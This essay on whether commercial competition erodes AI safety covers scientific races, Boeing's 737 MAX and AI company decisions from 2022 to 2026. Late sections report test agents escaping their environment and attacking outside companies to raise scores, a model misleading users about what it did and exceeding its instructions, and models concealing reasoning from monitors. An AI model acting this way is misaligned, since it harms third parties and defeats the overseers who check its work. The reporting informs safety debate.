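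Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality falls by 0.7 from the least to the most promising proteins in ordinary laboratories, and by 0.2 in the structural genomics groups. Difficulty affects both, so it can account for 0.2 of the fall in ordinary laboratories, and competition probably accounts for the other 0.5. In the real comparison, quality also fell clearly more steeply in ordinary laboratories.

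Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they described a project to scientists in several fields and randomly varied how competitive it seemed. Those who believed they had strong competition said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behavior, but random assignment rules out difficulty as the explanation, and the result agrees with the archive data.

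Later teams restored most of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Hurrying also helped other scientists, who got a usable structure about two months sooner. Unlike these poor protein structures, some mistakes in AI can't be left for someone to fix later.

### Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

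The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990). Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly if they were small. Commercial pressure may explain this, since an airline short of money may spend less on maintenance or training. But bad management could also cause both the low profits and the accidents, so the correlation does not prove that low profits made airlines less safe.

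Rose's finding is about money, not speed, and it can support either side of the argument over AI. It suggests that companies cut safety under financial pressure, as critics fear, but also that profitable companies can afford to be safer, as defenders of commercial AI say.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a clearer example of hurrying. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, which quickly won orders. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but in 2011 it chose the faster and cheaper option of putting larger engines on the existing 737. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

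Boeing also wanted to let airlines switch to the MAX without training pilots in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, which crashed, killing 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

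The crashes also had other causes. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the first crash, including poor maintenance and the crew's response. People also remember the MAX because it failed, while many other rushed aircraft may have flown safely. So the case shows how competition can lead a careful industry into a fatal design, but not how often it does. It also shows that a company can misjudge its own interest. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

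### Racing because of a belief

The evidence on pioneers matters for safety only if it affects what executives believe, since a mistaken belief that being first is decisive can cause a race too. Hill and Stein found large mistakes of this kind when they surveyed 822 structural biologists for *Scooped!*:

| | What scientists expected | What the archive showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after they submit a paper | 27% | 3% |
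| Chance of still publishing if that happens | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

On these figures, scientists expected to lose about 16% of their citations to this risk (0.27 × 0.59), roughly 25 times the true loss of about 0.6% (0.03 × 0.21). The archive also shows that scientists can hold this fear despite decades of public evidence against it.

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report something similar from exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI gives a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Their advice followed from this belief, although they may have been more hawkish to begin with, and the exercises concerned a government rather than companies.

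Racing can also be reasonable when the advantage is small. Golder and Tellis suggest that companies rush because the rare successes are so profitable. If leading the AI market is worth $1 trillion, and releasing a model early raises a company's chance of leading from 10% to 11%, then the early release is worth $10 billion to the company, probably more than most safety tests cost. If its managers wrongly believe that the chance rises to 40%, they will value the early release at $300 billion and accept far more risk.

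Better information might therefore reduce the pressure without removing it. Askell and her coauthors recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development for this reason. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* argues that it is a misconception that the first company to build AGI will gain a monopoly, although the race to build it is real. Executives could reply that AI differs from copying machines and diet cola because it can help build its own successor.

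### Why a lead in AI might last longer

In most fast-moving markets, each new generation of technology gives followers another chance. AI could break this pattern if the leader's current model speeds up work on the next one. Computer memory chips are a partial precedent, since success with one generation helped Samsung lead the next, though through profits and not because the chips did the research. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it had little competition, and reinvested them to be first with the next.

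A company's lead grows if its better AI helps it pull ahead faster than its rivals catch up by hiring its staff, reading its papers and studying its products. A modest change in how much the better AI helps can turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Suppose a company has a four-month lead, and each month its better AI adds 5% to the lead while copying by rivals removes 10%. After a year, the lead has shrunk to about two months. If better AI adds 15% instead, the lead grows to about seven months over the same year and keeps growing.

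In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) finds a threshold of this kind in a much more detailed model of two competing economies. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, early leads either faded or grew into extreme dominance. A leader could pull away by using AI to improve AI, but also by learning from wider use of its systems or by spending its extra income on more hardware. The model describes countries, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and never escapes control. It therefore shows only that a lasting lead is possible, and we can learn little from it about how likely one is for a company.

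A company's lead depends partly on whether it releases its best model. If it sells the model, rivals can use it in their own research and learn from its answers. If it keeps the model for its own researchers, it gives up sales but may extend its lead. Outsiders would then see a small gap between public products while the more important gap, between internal models, was growing.

Several kinds of data would help to show whether this is happening:

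- **The lag over several generations of models.** If followers fall from four months behind to six and then to nine, the leader's advantage is compounding. If the lead keeps changing hands, it probably isn't.
- **The gap in ability as well as in time.** Since September 2024 the best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of general ability, so a four-month lead is worth almost five points. If progress became twice as fast, the same four months would be worth more than nine.
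- **How much AI speeds up research.** Companies could give some teams their best internal model and others only public ones, then compare how long similar projects take.
- **Who is buying the hardware.** Sytsma recommends watching how fast investment in computing grows and how much developers learn from the use of their systems.

The lag is the only one of these with a useful public history. By SemiAnalysis's scores, open models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release, and came within 1.5 points of GPT-4o seven months after that model's release. The average lag of four months in early 2026 was shorter still, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that it was slightly longer than in October 2025. The lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 might mean that leads are lengthening again, or only that open models are weaker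 at such tasks.

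## What AI companies did under commercial pressure, 2022 to 2026

Since late 2022, AI companies have repeatedly had to choose between releasing a model sooner and working longer on its safety. The strongest evidence about those choices comes from internal documents and public admissions. Employees who speak anonymously may be right, but outsiders can't check their accounts, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters than contented ones. Lawyers write complaints to win cases, so the claims in them are weak evidence until a court tests them. Company denials also deserve caution, because companies have reputations to protect.

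For a case to support the argument that competition lowers safety, the company must have been under pressure, done less safety work, and had no better reason for doing less. Pressure is usually the easiest of these to show.

### Google and Microsoft respond to ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the public. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers could damage its reputation, CNBC reported. The company soon changed course. According to the *New York Times*, managers declared a "code red", and an internal presentation described a "green lane" that would speed up ethical review of AI products.

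Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. The *Times* reported that two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made false and dangerous statements. Bloomberg obtained internal messages in which one employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Google replied that it had limited the release and labeled Bard an experiment because of such concerns.

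In October 2022, a Microsoft vice president told the company's ethics and society team that he was moving most of them to other jobs. In a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer, he said there was very high pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". Microsoft laid off the rest of the team the following March but kept a separate office for responsible AI. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching program at the University of Texas, notes that Microsoft itself described the pace of the release as "frantic". Within days of the launch, the chatbot was threatening some users and declaring its love for others, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

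Microsoft also skipped a safety step. It had agreed with OpenAI that a joint board would approve major releases, but in late 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without asking the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disclosed this to the *Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it.

The pressure and the faster review in these cases are well documented, but it is less clear how much danger resulted. The chatbots' failures were mostly embarrassing, and a limited public trial is a kind of test. Google's earlier caution may have protected its search business as much as it protected the public.

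### Months of testing for GPT-4 and a week for GPT-4o

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent six months on safety work, with help from more than 50 outside experts. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that it took this time partly because it feared a race that would lower safety standards.

The wait probably did OpenAI little commercial harm, since no rival had released a comparable model. It was also only partial, because Bing had already been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, as Microsoft revealed on the day of the release. During the same months, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which used an older model. Employees got it ready in 13 days, the *Times* reported, partly because some executives worried that a competitor would release a chatbot first.

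Anthropic made a similar choice. It had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not sell it. In 2023 it explained that it had started selling Claude once the gap with the best public models was smaller, so by its own account its restraint depended partly on what competitors had already released. At first it admitted only users it had approved. In July 2023 it opened Claude 2 to everyone, Vox reported.

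OpenAI had more competition by May 13, 2024, when it presented GPT-4o, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told the *Washington Post* anonymously that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week and sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one said. A member of the testing team, also unnamed, thought the week had been long enough but agreed that it was not the best way to work. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

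Both sides therefore agree that the testing was hurried but disagree about whether it was adequate. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported, again citing anonymous sources, that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The system card OpenAI published in August rated persuasion as a medium risk, and the company's rules permitted release at that level.

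The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that Altman moved the launch up to beat Google and cut months of planned testing to a week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The allegation draws partly on the press reports, so it is not fully independent evidence. Longer testing might also have missed some faults, since OpenAI still had no release test for flattery a year later.

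### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Six people told *Fortune* anonymously that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

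The promise was smaller than it sounded because the 20% applied only to the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, the team's 20 units would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI could also have kept its promise by giving the team most of its share in the last two years of the period. It published no figures that would show whether it kept the promise.

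A personal conflict may explain part of the outcome. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and a team whose leader has fallen out with the boss may do badly in any organization. But the conflict doesn't explain Leike's complaint about products, which he made under his own name after leaving a well-paid job. His complaint is good evidence that safety research lost out on resources inside OpenAI, though it doesn't show by how much.

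### Shorter tests and late documents in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

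METR tested o3 for OpenAI before the release. It had access for three weeks and wrote that it had done its evaluation "in a relatively short time". Automation can help testers do more in three weeks than they once could, but they still need time to investigate odd results.

Several companies also released models before publishing the safety documents that should accompany them:

| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety document |
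|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Short report on April 16 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August |

Google said that the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a separate report because it was not a frontier model. The dates of releases and reports are public, but they prove only that a report was late, since a company may have finished its tests on time and published the results afterward. Even so, when a report is late, outsiders cannot object to its findings before millions of people use the model.

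OpenAI also revised its safety framework that April. The new version allows it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI announces this and judges that the overall risk does not rise much. Anthropic already had a similar clause.

### Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, set deployment standards against misuse by customers and security standards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The company replaced much of this in February 2026. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

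| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | A list of safeguards Anthropic will keep whatever its rivals do, and stricter advice for the whole industry, which "we cannot commit to following" alone |
| If safeguards are not ready | "we will pause training" of equally capable or stronger models until security is adequate | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk |
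| If rivals are less careful | A footnote: "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No promise to delay |
| Reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards for new models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and public safety goals that are not "hard commitments" |

Anthropic explicitly named competition as a reason. It argues in the policy that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

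Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not call the risk low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies ended after stronger models had come out. Governments had also done less than the company hoped, and it doubted that any company could protect a model against the most capable foreign intelligence services without government help.

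A US government deadline probably explains little of the change, though NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* points to it as another possible influence. In the same week, the US defense secretary gave Anthropic until Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose a contract. The Pentagon objected to limits on military use of Claude, which are separate from the scaling policy, and Anthropic had set at least one of the new policy's safety goals by February 19.

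It is harder to judge whether safety suffered. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the governance institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and the footnote already gave it a way out. They also explain that the old policy could reward self-deception, because if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a reason to find that the model falls just short. Their first reaction to the change was unfavorable. They came to see it more favorably, but still worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own rules.

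The new conditions for delay apply when Anthropic is far ahead or its rivals are being equally careful, which is when waiting would hurt its competitive position least. Anthropic's argument for this may be correct, but its firmest promise to delay no longer applies when competition is fiercest, in a close race against careless competitors.

The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February. Anthropic had also made a convenient change under the old system. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that such theft mattered little to the risks the standard addressed.

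Some of the new goals have led to work. Anthropic promised to build a system by January 2027 that would be at least as good at finding ways around its biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had been met, which is the weakness Williams and Freund see in the new arrangement.

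### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Rather than sell the model to the public, Anthropic gave access to selected companies and organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, to vetted professionals.

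Both companies gave up sales to the general public, at least for a time, but the restrictions also had commercial advantages. Mythos was expensive to run when Anthropic was short of computing power, and large companies were the customers most likely to pay for it. Withholding a model from general sale because it is too dangerous is also strong publicity. The decisions show that a company can restrict a valuable product, but not how much revenue it would give up to do so.

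### The July 2026 incident and OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for cybersecurity skills had escaped their test environment and attacked outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to score higher on the test. In August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, the company stopped testing models for two weeks, paused training of its next generation, called Astra, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources to safety.

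There is some evidence that hurry contributed to the incident. OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models as competition grew, Reuters reported. It often ran several evaluations at once, and they produced more data than employees could keep up with. No published document shows that a release deadline caused the escape, however, and similar accidents happened elsewhere. A list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* includes these disclosures:

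- **Anthropic, July 30.** After reviewing 141,000 test runs, it found that Claude had broken into three organizations.
- **Meta, August 5.** Its model attacked another company during a test by an outside contractor, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration.
- **Google, September 18.** Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

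Boston 25 News reported in *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) that Altman admitted OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing its own incidents. Companies may delay disclosure to avoid bad publicity, but investigations also take time.

In September, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for release in October. The model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done and to go beyond its instructions without asking. OpenAI had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persistent enough to finish hard tasks.

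This is strong evidence that a company under heavy pressure can still refuse to release a product. But refusing may also have been in OpenAI's commercial interest. Business customers would have noticed these faults, and another public failure after a summer of incidents could have hurt the company more than a delay. The August pause is weaker evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had little choice after an attack on real companies.

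### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 11 days after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It wanted to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, out of the teams that build its models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on stronger ones. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

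Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the six-week delay and called it "very substantial in a race" where US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month gap. But METR estimates that AI has helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as in 2025, KTVU reported. At that speed, Anthropic would still make about 92 weeks of progress at the 2025 rate in a year that included a six-week delay.

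Anthropic's February policy probably did not require this delay, since the company had neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its rivals were safe. That makes the delay the best example of a company slowing down voluntarily while competitors were close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This delay is easier to check than most such claims, though outsiders don't know the original schedule.

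Anthropic had other reasons to act. Protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition of safety advocates had declared that it was not a safe AI company. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors want, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and quoted Amodei calling the resulting delays "costly".

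### Resignations and warnings from staff

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of recklessness for continuing to develop advanced AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November he spoke to more than 100 protesters who wanted to ban the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its concern for safety as it grew to more than 5,000 people. The company said it remained true to its vision. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

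Coxon's and Robinson's sincerity is hard to doubt, because they spoke under their own names and people who resign usually give up money, but they could still be wrong. Coxon mainly objected to building such systems at all, rather than to Anthropic cutting a particular test to save time. Robinson's criticism bears more directly on safety work because he knew how OpenAI produced its reports.

In the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone, Axios reported. This is unusually direct testimony from people still working under that pressure. However, OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and a company that wants rules for everyone benefits from the claim that it can't act by itself.

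On November 24 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen mostly unnamed sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some of these models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Insiders disagreed about whether to restrict future models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

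OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". News of a delay at Anthropic followed within a week, but the delay was already under way. The company had told Axios that it had postponed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. The employees worried about what executives might do next for profit, which does not show that executives had already overruled a safety decision.

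### An outside scorecard

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the best-known comparison of companies' safety practices. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, from public documents and a questionnaire. Eight outside experts then graded eight companies on the scale that American schools use:

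| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people cannot control.

The grades mostly measure what companies disclose, so a company that does careful work in private will score badly, and a well-written policy earns credit even if employees ignore it. The panel was small, and its members weighed very different kinds of evidence. This edition came out before Anthropic's policy change and the incidents of 2026. The leading companies scored better than those trying to catch up, which does not fit the idea that commercial success by itself makes a company careless. But the leaders also have more money for safety and face more public scrutiny.

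### What the pattern supports

| Case | What happened to safety work | Evidence that competition mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Bing and Bard, 2022–23 | Faster reviews, and one trial without approval | Strong: a recording, internal messages and admissions |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Six months of work before release | OpenAI cited fear of a race, but had no close rival |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Tests squeezed into a week | Moderate: anonymous reports and a partial admission |
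| Superalignment, 2023–24 | Team lost its leaders and closed | Moderate: Leike's statement and anonymous reports |
| Tests and documents, 2025 | Less time, late publication | Moderate: public dates, METR and anonymous reports |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Weaker promises, more reporting | Strong: the company named it as a reason |
| Mythos, 2026 | Restricted access | Sales forgone, with some commercial benefits |
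| OpenAI's pause and canceled model, 2026 | More safety work, one product withdrawn | Restraint despite pressure, after serious incidents |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Six more weeks of preparation | Restraint with rivals close behind |

Competition has repeatedly led AI companies to shorten tests and weaken promises, including companies with different owners and reputations for caution. The best evidence comes from the companies themselves, not from anonymous critics. Overconfidence may explain some of the hurry, since executives who think a model is harmless will see little point in testing it for longer. Trout lists optimistic founders as a separate problem from the race for market share.

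The companies have also held models back, which we would not expect from simple greed. They did so mostly when no rival was close, when an accident had just happened, or when the model had faults that customers would notice. Anthropic's November delay doesn't fit any of these cases well, but it has lasted only six weeks so far.

These cases are better evidence of how companies behave than of how much danger results. News of hurried launches leaks to the press, but a decision to test for another month may never become public, and companies advertise the restraint that makes them look good. None of these cases proves that a test skipped for commercial reasons would have prevented a serious accident, but they do show that when a rival is about to launch, companies often sacrifice safety work that has no deadline or outside enforcement.

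## Can a company's legal structure put safety above profit?

When nobody outside a company enforces safety work, the company can try to bind itself by writing a public purpose into its legal charter, or by appointing a mission guardian, a person or body that can override investors to protect that purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, but their guardians have had to deal with founders, employees and business partners who have other kinds of power.

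### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of an ordinary corporation in Delaware, where most large US companies are registered, must put shareholders first. They can still pay for safety, because courts seldom question a decision that has a plausible business reason, but a large and open sacrifice of profit could get them sued. A public benefit corporation removes that obstacle, because its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose named in the charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

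The law doesn't set the weights for this balance. Fried and Reiter (2026), two legal scholars at Harvard, point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors could give profit a third of the weight in a decision, or a fifth, and that Anthropic's directors could also put investors first every time. In the earlier example, where a month's delay cost a company $1 billion in sales but saved the world an expected $5 billion, the directors of a public benefit corporation could lawfully either wait or release the model. The legal form helps directors who already want to be careful, but it doesn't require caution.

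Only shareholders can sue over how the directors weigh the public purpose. In an unlisted company, they need at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, so a rich Anthropic shareholder who cares about safety could now bring a case, but would probably lose. A decision stands if the directors were informed and had no personal conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Even directors who fail this test normally pay no damages. Someone injured by the company's AI may be able to sue, but only under other laws.

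Shareholders with enough votes can also remove a company's public purpose. Since 2020, Delaware has let them turn a public benefit corporation into an ordinary one by a simple majority vote, unless its charter requires a larger majority. CNBC reported that xAI, which Elon Musk founded as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, gave up that status the next year without announcing it.

### OpenAI's early promises

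OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that intended to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its directors chose their own successors, so no investor could replace them.

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter that addressed the danger of a race to build AGI. OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first. This condition would typically be met if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote most of the charter.

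In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this promise would reduce enmity, because a team that doesn't mind a rival winning has no reason to cut its own precautions. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify. A company that believes it is the most careful will never find a rival that qualifies, and no outsider has a clear right to enforce the promise. OpenAI has never announced that the conditions were met.

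OpenAI, a non-profit, could not raise enough in donations to pay for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, still under the non-profit's control, that could sell stakes to Microsoft and others. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and any profit beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI advised them to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation."

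A cap this high changes little unless a company succeeds enormously. Someone who invested $10 million would keep all returns up to $1 billion, and until then would want growth as much as any other investor. Extra profit would stop being a reason to take extra risks only above the cap. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, apparently in part because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on its removal.

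### How OpenAI's board lost in five days

In November 2023 the non-profit's directors had about as much legal power as guardians can have. They controlled the subsidiary completely, had no duty to make money for its investors, and could not be dismissed by them. Fried and Reiter reconstruct what happened when they used this power:

1. **Friday, November 17.** The board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, learned of this only moments before. Greg Brockman, who had chaired the board, quit.
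2. **The weekend.** Microsoft, the venture fund Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own managers pressed for Altman's return. The board refused and on Sunday named an outsider as interim chief executive.
3. **Sunday night.** Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.
4. **Monday.** About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever signed it, although he had voted for the dismissal. So did Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday.
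5. **Wednesday, November 22.** The board gave in. Altman returned, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only one stayed.

The employees' shares gave them a reason to oppose the board, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to quit credible. Many employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal, led by Thrive, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. An employee who held $2 million in shares and expected them to lose half their value if the board won stood to lose $1 million. Without another employer ready to take everyone, quitting would have been expensive and the threat hard to believe. Microsoft's offer let employees make the threat at little financial cost, and each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign.

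The offer also changed the choice facing the board. When a manager protested that the directors could not let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That might be true if it would end dangerous work. By Monday, however, the work would probably have continued elsewhere:

| If the board | Who builds the AI | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
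| Holds firm | Altman and most of the staff, at Microsoft | Microsoft's board, which its shareholders elect |
| Gives in | Altman and most of the staff, at OpenAI | A new non-profit board |

Even directors who cared nothing for profit had a reason to prefer the second outcome. They could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they could not stop the staff from leaving and taking their skills to a company without such directors.

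Employees had reasons besides money to revolt. Many admired Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it dismissed him. It is also uncertain how far the dismissal concerned safety. Press reports described directors worried about haste, but WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to review the events, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is good evidence that staff and a business partner can defeat a board, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board tried to hold back one dangerous model and explained why.

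### The terms two attorneys general set

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the non-profit into a large shareholder without control. It needed the approval of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it operates, because these officials supervise charities. After talks with them OpenAI dropped the plan, and in October 2025 it completed a different one. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it under these main conditions:

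- On matters of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' interests at all.
- The Foundation's safety committee can order safeguards or halt a release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The Foundation appoints every director of the company, and most of them must be independent of management.

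Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year if two-thirds of their votes agree, but the Foundation picks the replacements. On paper, this structure is much stronger than an ordinary public benefit corporation, because the directors do not have to balance safety against other interests. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, but Fried considers that change minor because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

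The weakness is that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they mostly oversee themselves. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Altman chose the current board. The Foundation also has money at stake. It received 26% of the company in the restructuring, against 27% for Microsoft and 47% for other investors and staff. If a delay lowers the company's value, the Foundation has less to spend on its charitable work.

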